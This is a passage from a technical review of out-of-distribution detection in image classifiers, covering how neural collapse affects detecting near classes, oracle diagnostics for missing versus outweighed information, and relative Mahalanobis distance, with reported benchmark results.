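Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, also point to a theoretical result that, for feature vectors of limited length, cross-entropy reaches its minimum only if all images of a class have identical features. At that minimum, the features no longer contain anything that distinguishes one beagle from another, including any trait that would distinguish a beagle from a foxhound.

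Which differences training removes depends on the other classes in the training set. A basset hound has a beagle's coat but very short legs, so adding basset hounds would force the network to keep information about leg length, which would make foxhounds easier to detect. This may partly explain why training on 80 additional classes helped so much in Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-100 experiment.

### When a smaller difference matters

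Shrinking a difference does not necessarily hide it. Suppose foxhounds average 3 units higher than beagles on the leg-length feature, and beagles have a standard deviation of 1. If training divides this feature by ten, the gap becomes 0.3 and the standard deviation becomes 0.1. Mahalanobis distance divides the gap by the standard deviation, so it is 3 in both cases.

In practice, scatter also has other causes. If unrelated variation adds a standard deviation of 0.3 along the same direction, and training doesn't shrink it, ranking images by this feature gives an AUROC of 98% before the shrinkage and 75% after.

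The detector's own arithmetic can have the same effect. Many implementations of Mahalanobis distance add a small constant to every variance so that the covariance matrix can be inverted. With a constant of 0.1, and ignoring the unrelated variation, the foxhound's squared distance along this direction falls from 8.2 to 0.8. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that the constant limits how much Mahalanobis distance can amplify features outside the class directions. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't rescale directions, so it loses the difference sooner.

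The theoretical argument that collapse helps detection assumes that the gap between known and new scores survives. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a detector's errors vanish as the scatter of the known scores goes to zero. It bounds the share of known images wrongly flagged by $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\sigma$ is the scatter of the known scores and $\Delta$ is the gap between the average known and new scores. The proof requires $\Delta$ to stay above a fixed minimum as $\sigma$ shrinks. That is plausible for a new class that differs in a way the network still represents. For the foxhound, $\Delta$ shrinks along with $\sigma$. If $\Delta$ stays at $3\sigma$, the bound stays at 4/9, however strong the collapse becomes.

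So stronger collapse could help or hurt detection, depending on whether the features of new images stay in place as those of the known classes cluster more tightly. Experiments are needed to find out which happens for near classes.

### Varying the strength of collapse

The most detailed results come from Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They conclude that stronger collapse improves detection but makes the features less useful for learning new classes. To measure collapse, they compare the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the covariance of the class means, $\Sigma_B$:

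$$\text{NC1}=\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, and a lower value means stronger collapse. Harun and colleagues trained a VGG17, an older type of convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes and designed it to have both weakly and strongly collapsed layers. An extra loss term in the main part of the network weakens collapse there by pushing each image's features away from its nearest neighbour's. Two more layers, with fixed weights arranged symmetrically, then strengthen collapse before the final classification layer. In a second network, they also fixed the weights of the final layer, which made the collapse much stronger.

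The table compares the three levels of collapse. The detector is the energy score, which uses the logits. "Confusion" is the error of a classifier that Harun and colleagues trained on the frozen features to distinguish the new classes from each other.

| New images | FPR95, NC1 = 2.18 | FPR95, NC1 = 0.39 | FPR95, NC1 = 0.09 | Confusion, NC1 = 2.18 | Confusion, NC1 = 0.39 | Confusion, NC1 = 0.09 |
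| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 97% | 76% | 96% | 22% | 43% | 72% |
| NINCO | 85% | 68% | 68% | 24% | 65% | 97% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 85% | 57% | 56% | 64% | 82% | 97% |
| Flowers | 82% | 42% | 73% | 25% | 65% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98% | 48% | 26% | 47% | 66% | 84% |
| Average of all eight sets | 88% | 65% | 69% | 42% | 66% | 84% |

The confusion figures confirm that collapse removes information. The error in telling NINCO's 64 classes apart rises from 24% to 97% with the most collapsed features, about what guessing would give. But features that lose the differences among new classes don't necessarily lose the difference between new and known ones. The detector catches as many NINCO images with the most collapsed features as it does at the middle level.

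Pets is the closest of these test sets to the dog example, because the known classes include 19 dog breeds. Detection on Pets improved by 21 points from the weakest to the middle level of collapse, but lost nearly all of that gain at the strongest level. On CIFAR-100, going from the middle to the strongest level cut FPR95 almost in half. The average over the eight sets changed by only four points, which hides both effects.

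CIFAR-100 is usually a near test set, but it isn't one here because Harun and colleagues enlarged its 32-pixel images to 224 pixels to match the ImageNet photographs. The enlarged images are blurrier than those photographs, so a detector could respond to the blur instead of the class. A smaller flaw is that two of the 37 breeds in Pets, boxers and Chihuahuas, are known classes in this experiment. Detection on aircraft, another of the eight sets, fails at every level of collapse, with an FPR95 of about 99%. One of the known classes is "wing", which in ImageNet means an aircraft's wing, so accepting those images may often be correct.

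An intermediate amount of collapse may be best for detecting the closest classes. Besides the two networks in the table, Harun and colleagues report eight other VGG17 versions with different extra layers, losses or normalization. Among all ten, FPR95 on Pets was lowest, at 74% to 76%, when NC1 in the extra layers was between 0.37 and 0.39. It rose to 79%, 84% and finally 96% as collapse got stronger, and was between 82% and 89% when collapse was weaker. On NINCO, FPR95 was between 65% and 70% for nine of the ten versions, with no clear trend. The pattern on Pets is suggestive at best, because the versions differ in more than their collapse and the results don't include the spread over repeated runs.

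NC1 alone does not determine detection performance. An ordinary VGG17 with an NC1 of 0.77 had an average FPR95 of 95%, worse than the 88% for the much less collapsed features in the table.

### Normalizing the features during training

L2 normalization, which divides each feature vector by its length before the final layer, is a simpler way to speed up collapse. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 15 training runs per setting. The detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class and flags images whose features fall in low-density regions, much like Mahalanobis distance. After 60 epochs (passes through the training set), normalization had lowered a ResNet-18's average NC1 from 2.69 to 0.17. AUROC rose from 82.4% to 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.2% to 93.8% on house numbers.

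Here, stronger collapse goes with better detection on both sets, and the near set gains more. However, the normalized networks also learned the task better in the same time, reaching 92.7% accuracy against 89.8% for the unnormalized ones. Compared with unnormalized networks trained for 350 epochs, their detection gain on CIFAR-100 is only 0.6 points. Across 15 of these longer runs, AUROC rose as the class means became more symmetric over the whole of training, but the two were no longer correlated after epoch 150. Much of the apparent benefit of collapse may therefore come from learning to classify at all. Longer training does not always improve detection. For example, the Mahalanobis score of one genomics model worsened as training went on.

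The follow-up by Haas and colleagues gives a different explanation for why normalization helps, and says that collapse isn't necessary for it. Without normalization, they argue, cross-entropy pushes all feature vectors towards the same length, so the length carries little information about how familiar an image is. With normalization, the final layer never sees the length, which is then free to vary. The gradient $g$ is also perpendicular to the feature vector $z$, so a step of size $\eta$ along it always makes the vector longer:

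$$\|z-\eta g\|^2=\|z\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2$$

Haas and colleagues suggest that features common to many training images receive the most updates and grow the longest, so length measures familiarity. They use the length before normalization as the detector's score.

On networks trained on CIFAR-10, normalization improved detection of both near and far classes. With a ResNet-18, it raised AUROC from 81.0% to 88.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 77.8% to 97.4% on house numbers. On networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, AUROC rose from 65.7% to 85.4% on house numbers but fell from 63.5% to 62.0% on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

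The loss is small, and the ResNet-18's accuracy also fell, from 46.5% to 39.9%, so the normalized network may just have been worse. Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 also share some classes, such as chimpanzees and oranges, which no detector should flag. Still, the result shows that detection can improve greatly on far inputs without improving on near ones.

### Pulling features towards their class centres

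CenterLoss tightens classes directly by penalizing the distance between each image's features and the centre of its class. Ray (2026) reports in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that CenterLoss harms detection, which appears to contradict Harun and colleagues. The study used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with features from a middle stage and the last stage. A small additional network combines Mahalanobis distance, cosine to the nearest class mean and prediction uncertainty into one score. Adding CenterLoss lowered AUROC from 90.8% to 89.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 93.7% to 91.6% on house numbers, while accuracy rose slightly.

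The CIFAR-100 images in this test are not very similar to CIFAR-10's. Ray kept 50 classes, such as flowers, fruits and household items, and left out those related to CIFAR-10's, such as bears and foxes, which would most resemble the foxhound. House numbers are also not an entirely new kind of image, because the small additional network had trained on other images from the same dataset.

The differences could also be due to chance. Each version was trained only once, and their average AUROC over the three test sets differed by 1.2 points. Over five runs with CenterLoss, that average varied by ±0.85 points. Ray suggests that very tight classes distort the covariance that Mahalanobis distance relies on, or make images that fall between classes harder to detect. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them, and it provides almost no evidence about lookalikes.

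### Restoring the features that training discards

If collapse removes useful differences, restoring them should help. In two 2026 studies that tried this, most of the success was with inputs far from the training classes.

Yang and colleagues studied classifiers whose training images all come from one kind of source, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Properties that all the known classes share, such as the look of the slides, don't help tell them apart. Training with cross-entropy therefore does little to preserve these properties, just as it does little to preserve leg length in the dog classifier. On six of eight datasets, the network's features varied in about as many effective dimensions as there were classes. A detector could then have an FPR95 above 50% even on inputs from a completely different source.

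The proposed remedy trains the classifier to reproduce the parts of DINOv2's features that don't distinguish the known classes. DINOv2 is a network that learned from varied images without labels. On ResNet-50 networks, this training lowered the average FPR95 on far inputs by 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 for nearest-neighbour distance. Detection of near classes, which here are held-out classes from the same source, improved only slightly.

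Richer features may not be enough. With DINOv2's own features, a detector wrongly accepted 1.09% of far inputs but 81.21% of inputs from held-out classes from the same source. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of class structure in features learned without labels. In the dog example, such a network may well represent leg length, but along with pose, lighting, background and everything else that varies between photographs. A foxhound then differs from the average beagle no more than many beagles do. Training on breed labels helps by removing much of that unrelated variation, but it may also remove leg length.

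Peng and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and try to recover weak differences from its features. They compute one nearest-neighbour distance in the principal subspace and another in the residual, rescale each by its spread on known images, and add them with fixed weights. A small deviation in the residual can then count as much as a large one in the principal subspace.

Rescaling the residual can amplify a difference that training has made small, but it also amplifies any noise in the residual. For a CIFAR-100 network, it reduced FPR95 on handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. The new datasets in the main CIFAR tests, such as digits, textures and scenes, are all far from the training classes, so these tests can't support the paper's claim that existing detectors are already good at detecting subtle class differences. On ImageNet, the method lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 42.5% to 40.5%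 but raised it on ImageNet-O from 64.9% to 74.5%. The average over seven test sets improved by 2.5 points.

### Why the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all near classes as one kind. *BootOOD* argues that near new classes may lie between the known class means, like the in-between image in the three-feature network. It creates artificial examples by mixing the features of two images from different known classes, $\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j$, and trains the network to give them shorter feature vectors than those of known images. Collapse should help detect these new classes, because tighter known classes leave more empty space between them. It does not help detect a foxhound whose features lie at the beagle mean. When a test set contains both kinds of new class, the result depends on the proportion of each.

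The studies also use different scores, and collapse can help one score and harm another on the same features. The methods used to change collapse had side effects, such as altering accuracy or adding layers, which could explain some of the differences.

Training can remove differences a detector needs, but stronger collapse does not always worsen detection of near classes. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 are tested on CIFAR-100, stronger collapse mostly goes with better detection. The clearest evidence of harm comes from a single strongly collapsed network tested on dog and cat breeds. A better experiment would train the same network to several levels of collapse, repeat each run, and report distance-based scores separately for each held-out breed. Until then, testing on held-out sibling classes is a more reliable way to choose between training methods than using a collapse measure or an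 average over many test sets.

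## Testing whether the distinguishing information is absent or outweighed

When a detector misses a new class, training may have removed the information that distinguishes it from the training classes, or the features may still contain that information but other variation outweighs it in the score. A better way of computing the score might be enough only in the second case. Li and colleagues proposed a way to tell which has happened. It needs images of the new class, so it can explain a failure in testing but can't serve as a detector.

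### The procedure

1. Compute the network's features for a set of known-class images and a set of new-class images, and split both into a fitting half and a test half.
2. On the fitting half, train a linear classifier to separate known features from new ones, and measure its AUROC on the test half. Li and colleagues call this classifier the oracle, because it has seen the new class, which no real detector has.
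3. Compute the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on the same test images.
4. Run a principal component analysis on the known and new features together. Recompute Mahalanobis distance using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, and keep the best of the four results.

The difference between 100% and the oracle's AUROC estimates how much information the features lack. The gain in the last step estimates how much irrelevant directions lower the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance. If the oracle reaches 95%, Mahalanobis distance 75% and the reduced version 88%, then 5 points of the 25-point shortfall come from missing information, 13 from irrelevant directions and 7 from other weaknesses of the score.

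Irrelevant directions can cost a lot. Suppose a new class differs from a known one by three standard deviations along one direction and not at all along the others, and that all directions vary independently. A linear classifier that knows the right direction gets an AUROC of 98%. Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all directions, so random variation in the others hides the difference. With $d$ directions and a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations, its AUROC is roughly

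$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4d+4\delta^2}}\right)$$

when $d$ is large, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\delta=3$, that gives 70% with 64 directions, 58% with 512 and 54% with 2,048.

Li and colleagues conclude that their network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, never learned what separates dogs from cats. Their evidence is the near-chance AUROC of Mahalanobis distance and a plot of the first two principal components, in which the dogs almost entirely overlap with the cats. But the network, a ResNet-18, has 512 features, so the difference could lie in any of the other components. By the formula above, the Mahalanobis AUROC of 53.7% is consistent with a difference of about 2.1 standard deviations along a single direction, which an oracle would detect with an AUROC of about 93%. Training could plausibly have removed the difference, since the network could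 reach 95% accuracy without it, but only an oracle fitted to the dogs could confirm this.

### Results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues applied the full procedure to four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-S and ViT-B) and three test sets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist). On the harder test sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate known from new images, so some of the information was missing or at least not linearly readable. Irrelevant directions were also a large problem. Keeping only the number of components that worked best raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. ViM and relative Mahalanobis distance, which are designed to discount irrelevant directions using known images alone, brought little or no improvement for the transformers on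 ImageNet-OOD.

The useful components also differed between test sets. On ViT-S, the first 32 components of the combined ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD features improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. Someone who doesn't know which new classes to expect therefore can't simply choose the right components in advance.

However, the component step both uses the new images to choose directions and drops the directions with the least variation, where Mahalanobis distance magnifies small deviations the most. Dropping those directions may help even without any new images. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which removes the magnification. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily, although the resulting model fit the known features less and less well.

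*Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a similar problem in a detector that measures how a transformer responds when parts of it are switched off. In four tests, Mahalanobis distance gave 9% to 27% of its weight to directions that carried at most 0.5% of the difference between known and new inputs.

A simple control would repeat the component step using principal components computed from the known images only. A real detector could achieve any gain that remains, and only the lost gain depends on having seen the new class. Choosing among the four component counts on one set of images and measuring the gain on another would also avoid slightly overestimating it.

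### When the oracle is too pessimistic or too optimistic

A linear oracle is not a strict upper bound, because some non-linear scores can do better. In the three-feature network used earlier, suppose equal numbers of new images lie halfway between each pair of known class means. The new and known images then have the same average, and no linear score gets an AUROC above about 56%. Mahalanobis distance, as before, gets almost 100%. Someone relying on the oracle would wrongly conclude that the features lack the information.

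Fitting a small non-linear network as a second oracle tests whether the linear oracle misses information. Lee and Kang (2026) compared the two in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. On 11 ImageNet networks, the linear oracle averaged 98.91% and the non-linear one 99.08%. On six CIFAR-100 networks, the averages were 94.51% and 94.21%, respectively. The linear oracle therefore seems adequate for whole test sets, though these averages could hide an individual class for which it isn't.

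The oracle is more likely to score too high, by learning to recognize the test set's images rather than its new classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* fitted linear oracles to the features of four networks and compared them with the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, both fitted only on known images.

| Network | Known classes | "New" images | Oracle | Better distance score |
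| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.5% |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 100.0% | 76.7% |

STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so a perfect detector of new classes would flag only the tenth, monkeys, and get an AUROC of about 55%. The oracle's AUROC of 100% must come mostly from differences in how the two datasets' images look. With a test set like this, you can't tell from a large gap between the oracle and Mahalanobis distance whether the features contain information about the class.

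Lee and Kang measured how much of an oracle's advantage is specific to one test set. They fitted the oracle either on half of the new images from that test set or on new images from all the other test sets. They compared both versions with a score that uses the distances to the class means and needs no new images.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle fitted on the same test set | 98.91% | 94.51% |
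| Oracle fitted on the other test sets | 91.65% | 74.70% |
| No fitting on new images | 89.13% | 80.84% |

On ImageNet, the oracle loses about three-quarters of its advantage over the unfitted score when it is fitted without the test set. The remaining 2.5 points show that different kinds of new images share some useful directions. On CIFAR-100, the oracle fitted on other data does worse than the unfitted score. The drop is more serious at a fixed threshold, where the oracle's FPR95 on ImageNet rises from 5% to 35%.

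For a linear score, the loss has a simple geometric form. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the average features of new test set $t$ and those of the known images, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average difference for the other test sets. If distances are in units of the known images' variation, moving to an unfamiliar test set reduces the separation between known and new images by

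$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

The loss is zero if all new images differ from the known ones in the same direction, and it grows as the directions diverge. Predictions from this formula had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the losses that Lee and Kang measured on ImageNet.

To find out what the oracle learns, they also gave one oracle an image's distances to all the class means in a fixed class order, and another the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. Access to the test set beforehand gave the oracle with the fixed class order an advantage of 8.3 points, and the other 3.1. On CIFAR-100, the advantages were 16.8 and 6.8. Much of the advantage therefore comes from learning which known classes a particular set of new images resembles. That would help an oracle detect fur seals that look like sea lions, for example, but not spiders that look like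 other spiders.

The diagnostic is most informative when the known and new classes come from the same source, because the oracle then has little to use except the class. In one such test, *Decodable but Not Detectable* held out posts about Mac hardware from a text classifier trained on newsgroup messages. The oracle reached 91%, while the better distance score reached 57%. Some of the distinguishing information was absent, but the distance scores did not capture most of what was present.

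A single image class may have only about a hundred examples for fitting an oracle to 2,048 features, so a low AUROC can mean that the oracle had too little data. Penalizing large weights and repeating the split several times helps check for this.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues use these results to argue more broadly against detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Such detectors measure either distance from the training features or uncertainty about which known label to choose, and neither is the probability that an image comes from a different distribution.

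A network can be confident about a new class and uncertain about known ones. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. ImageNet photographs that show several known objects often make a network uncertain, and uncertainty scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

The distinction between absent and outweighed information has a mathematical basis. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that no score catches more new inputs at the same rate of false alarms than the ratio $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{known}}(x)$. Computing this ratio requires the distribution of new inputs, so a detector fitted only on known inputs can estimate the denominator at best.

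Li and colleagues illustrate this with known inputs from a normal distribution centred on 0 and new inputs from the same distribution shifted to centre on 2. Scoring inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 86%. Treating larger numbers as more likely to be new gives 92%, but nothing in the known inputs indicates that new ones will be larger rather than smaller.

#### Remedies that Li and colleagues tested

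Combining scores does not supply the missing information. Li and colleagues summed normalized Mahalanobis distance and MSP scores, which helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Newer combinations may be more reliable. *CORE* (2026) splits the features into a part that determines the classifier's confidence and a part that the logits don't use, then scores each part separately and adds the results. It had the highest average AUROC (84.9%) across five network-dataset pairs and came first on three of them.

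Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about example images from outside its known classes. This improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new datasets, but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on known objects with a changed appearance. Adding an "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

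Larger networks trained on more data do better, but they don't remove the problem. At the usual 95% threshold, the maximum logit accepted 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with ViT-G, the largest DINOv2 network. An oracle on ViT-G's features still fell more than 5 points short of 100%, and Mahalanobis distance improved considerably when Li and colleagues selected the best components for it.

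#### How far the argument goes

By this argument, training a classifier doesn't guarantee good detection, but good detection may still be possible. On the ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10, a distance score fitted without any images from the new classes got 97.0% on CIFAR-100, and the oracle got 97.1%, so measuring something other than novelty made almost no difference here. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so this result doesn't show that training on the ten known classes alone would have been enough.

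*Decodable but Not Detectable* discusses Li and colleagues' argument and states the limitation more precisely. If the known features form a single cloud and the new features have the same covariance, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on how far apart the two means are, but not on the direction of the difference. The detector can't give extra weight to the direction that separates them, but it can still succeed if the difference is large enough. An earlier version reported that the gap to the oracle grows as new inputs become more similar to known ones. The author withdrew this claim because the similarity measure was a detector's own score. With an independent measure, the correlation was almost zero.

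A detector can be useful without being perfect. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a safety monitor should be judged by how many wrong predictions it discards rather than by whether it identifies unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, flagging an image from a known class is a success if the classifier would have mislabelled it. But accepting an image from a new class is still an error, so the standard doesn't make new classes that resemble the training classes any easier to detect.

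### When known inputs are enough

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use learning theory to study the more general question of whether any algorithm can detect new inputs after seeing only known ones. They call detection learnable if an algorithm, given enough known inputs, can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error. Whether detection is learnable depends on what one can assume about the known and new inputs.

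| Assumption | Learnable? | Can one fix the number of known inputs needed in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The known and new regions don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a given size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of either known or new inputs is suitably smooth | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
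| They don't overlap, and the known region has no holes or dents | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the known inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

A detector can fail even when known and new inputs don't overlap, because new inputs could occupy arbitrarily small spaces between the known examples. But if no new input lies within a distance $\tau$ of the known region, an algorithm can accept everything within $\tau$ of a known example and flag the rest. It never accepts a new input, and it wrongly flags fewer known inputs as examples accumulate. This algorithm is a nearest-neighbour detector, so the theory gives some support to a method already in use.

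The guarantee is much weaker in practice. Covering a region of width $R$ with neighbourhoods of size $\tau$ can take on the order of $(R/\tau)^d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, which is infeasible for 2,048 unrestricted features. Real features vary in far fewer effective dimensions, which reduces the number of examples needed, but the gap must then exist within those dimensions.

A classifier can also destroy a gap that exists between the images themselves. In their study of classifiers trained on images from a single kind of source, Yang and colleagues derive a limit on how different the nearest-neighbour scores of known and new images can then be. Let $\varepsilon$ measure the difference between known and new features within the directions that separate the known classes, and let $r^2$ bound their average squared length outside those directions. The distance between the two distributions of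 scores is at most

$$\varepsilon+4r^2$$

If a new class resembles a known one within those directions and the features have almost no length outside them, both terms are small and the scores are nearly equal. The bound limits the absolute size of the difference, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A tiny difference can still separate the classes if the scores of known images vary even less, so the oracle is worth running before concluding that the information is absent.

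## Correcting Mahalanobis distance for directions shared by all classes

When the features still contain what distinguishes a new class, a better score might detect that class without the images of it that the oracle uses. Several corrections to Mahalanobis distance try to do this using only images of the known classes.

### How one direction gets lost in the sum

Let $v_1,\dots,v_d$ be the eigenvectors of the shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $\lambda_i$ the variance of the training features along $v_i$. The squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean $\mu_k$ is then a sum with one term per direction:

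$$D_k^2(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad l_i=v_i\cdot\big(h(x)-\mu_k\big)$$

If the known features are Gaussian, every term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 for known images, whether or not its direction helps to recognize new classes.

Suppose there is a single known class with 512 features, and a new class differs from it by 4 standard deviations in one direction only. The known images have an average total of 512, with a standard deviation of 32. In the informative direction, the new images' term averages 1 + 4² = 17, so their total averages 528, with a standard deviation of 33. The gap of 16 is only half a standard deviation, which gives

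$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{16}{\sqrt{1024+1088}}\right)\approx 0.64$$

The informative term alone would give an AUROC of about 0.995. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the full sum accepts about 87% of the new images, while the informative term alone accepts about 2%.

### The top 120 directions

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. They sorted the directions by variance and compared the average terms for CIFAR-100 test images and for images from CIFAR-10, the new classes. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger terms. In the remaining directions, the averages were about the same, but those directions still made up a large part of the total.

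There is probably a reason the number is 120. The means of 100 classes span at most 99 dimensions, so the useful directions may be roughly those in which the known classes differ. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest that the top directions carry class-specific information and the others describe features common to all the images.

Dropping the later directions improved detection, but finding the best number to keep required CIFAR-10 images. AUROC peaked at 79.72% with the top 76 directions, then fell towards the full distance's 75% as more were added.

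### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues' correction needs no such choice. It fits a second Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their labels, with the global mean $\mu_G$ and the total covariance $\Sigma_0$. The score then measures how much better the nearest class explains an image than this background model does. The log-density of an image under class $k$ is $-\tfrac12 D_k^2$ plus a constant, and under the background model it is $-\tfrac12 D_0^2$ plus another constant, where $D_0^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to $\mu_G$ computed with $\Sigma_0$. The log of the likelihood ratio is therefore

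$$\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_0(x)}=-\tfrac12\big(D_k^2(x)-D_0^2(x)\big)+\text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't affect the order of the images, so the detector can use the relative distance

$$\text{RMD}(x)=\min_k D_k^2(x)-D_0^2(x)$$

The total covariance is the covariance within classes plus the covariance of the class means. To see what the subtraction removes, assume that both have the same eigenvectors, and let $b_i$ be the variance of the class means along direction $i$. With $u_i$ and $m_{k,i}$ as the positions of the image and the class mean, measured from the global mean, direction $i$ contributes

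$$\frac{(u_i-m_{k,i})^2}{\lambda_i}-\frac{u_i^2}{\lambda_i+b_i}$$

If every class has the same mean in this direction, $m_{k,i}$ and $b_i$ are both zero, and the two terms cancel for every image. If the class means are far apart, $b_i$ is much larger than $\lambda_i$, so the second term is small and the result is close to the plain distance.

Ren and colleagues checked this with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. The two known classes had a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. In the first dimension, they were centred on −1 and 1, and the new inputs were centred on −3 and 3. Plain Mahalanobis distance got an AUROC of 83.13%, even though the new inputs were centred 8 standard deviations from the centre of the nearest class, while relative distance got 100%.

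The simulation favours the correction because the new inputs differ along the one direction that separates the known classes. In the single-class example above, relative distance would be zero for every image, known or new, because the class model and the background model are the same.

The correction can also make the detector miss a new class that the plain distance would catch. In the three-feature network used earlier, the plain distance flags the image at (1, 0, 0.8) because its unfamiliar component along the third axis gives it a squared distance of 64. All three known classes have the same mean on that axis, so the background model also assigns 64 to that component, and the two cancel. The relative distance is about −2, while known images average 0 and 95% of them are below about 4, so the corrected detector accepts the image. The foxhound's long legs would cancel in the same way if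 beagles, poodles and Dalmatians had the same average on the leg-length feature.

#### Results

The table gives Ren and colleagues' AUROC results. In the genomics task, the network classifies DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, and the new inputs come from 60 other classes.

| Network | Known classes | New classes | MSP | Plain distance | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
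| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.14% | 74.91% | 81.01% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.27% | 88.49% | 89.71% |
| Convolutional network | Genomics | Genomics | 66.53% | 53.10% | 68.98% |
| ViT-B, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | – | 67.19% | 79.91% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 94.42% | 93.09% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 99.50% | 99.87% | 98.82% |

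Relative distance improves on plain distance by a large margin in some rows, but much of that gain reflects how poorly plain distance performs. On the two Wide ResNets, relative distance beats MSP by less than one point.

On the genomics task, plain distance also got worse as the classifier improved. Its AUROC reached 66.19% after 50,000 training steps, when the network classified 82.20% of test sequences correctly. After 500,000 steps, accuracy had risen to 85.71%, but the AUROC had fallen to 53.10%. Relative distance rose with accuracy and then levelled off, so nobody has to guess when to stop training. But it may not recover everything that training removes. With a BERT language model pretrained on DNA sequences, the AUROC of plain distance peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning, while that of relative distance was at 72.04% at the end.

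The correction did not help the fine-tuned vision transformer, on which plain distance was slightly better in both directions. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning with labels makes most features class-specific, leaving little for the correction to cancel. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) supports this, finding that relative distance helped most on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. On twelve networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, plain and relative distance both averaged 37.2% FPR95 over five test sets.

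### Why the other directions matter for far inputs

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020), published a year before Ren and colleagues' analysis, reached almost the opposite conclusion about which directions are useful. Kamoi and Kobayashi wanted to explain why the plain distance worked so well despite its implausible assumption that all classes have the same covariance. They trained a ResNet with 512 features on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the new images.

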